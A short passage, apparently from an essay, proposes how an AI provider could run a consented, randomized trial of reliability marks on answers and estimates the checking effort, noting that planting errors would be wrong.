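A provider could run such a trial by showing marks for several months to a random half of the users who agreed to take part. It could record which sources they opened and ask a sample of them what other checks they made. Planting errors in answers that people intend to act on would be wrong, so specialists would have to look for naturally occurring errors. At an error rate of 2%, a sample of 10,000 claims would contain about 200 errors, and checking the sample at three minutes a claim would take 500 hours. That is a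 modest amount of work for a company with hundreds of millions of users. It would also measure the share of errors that the marks caught, which users need to know to judge how far to trust an unmarked claim.
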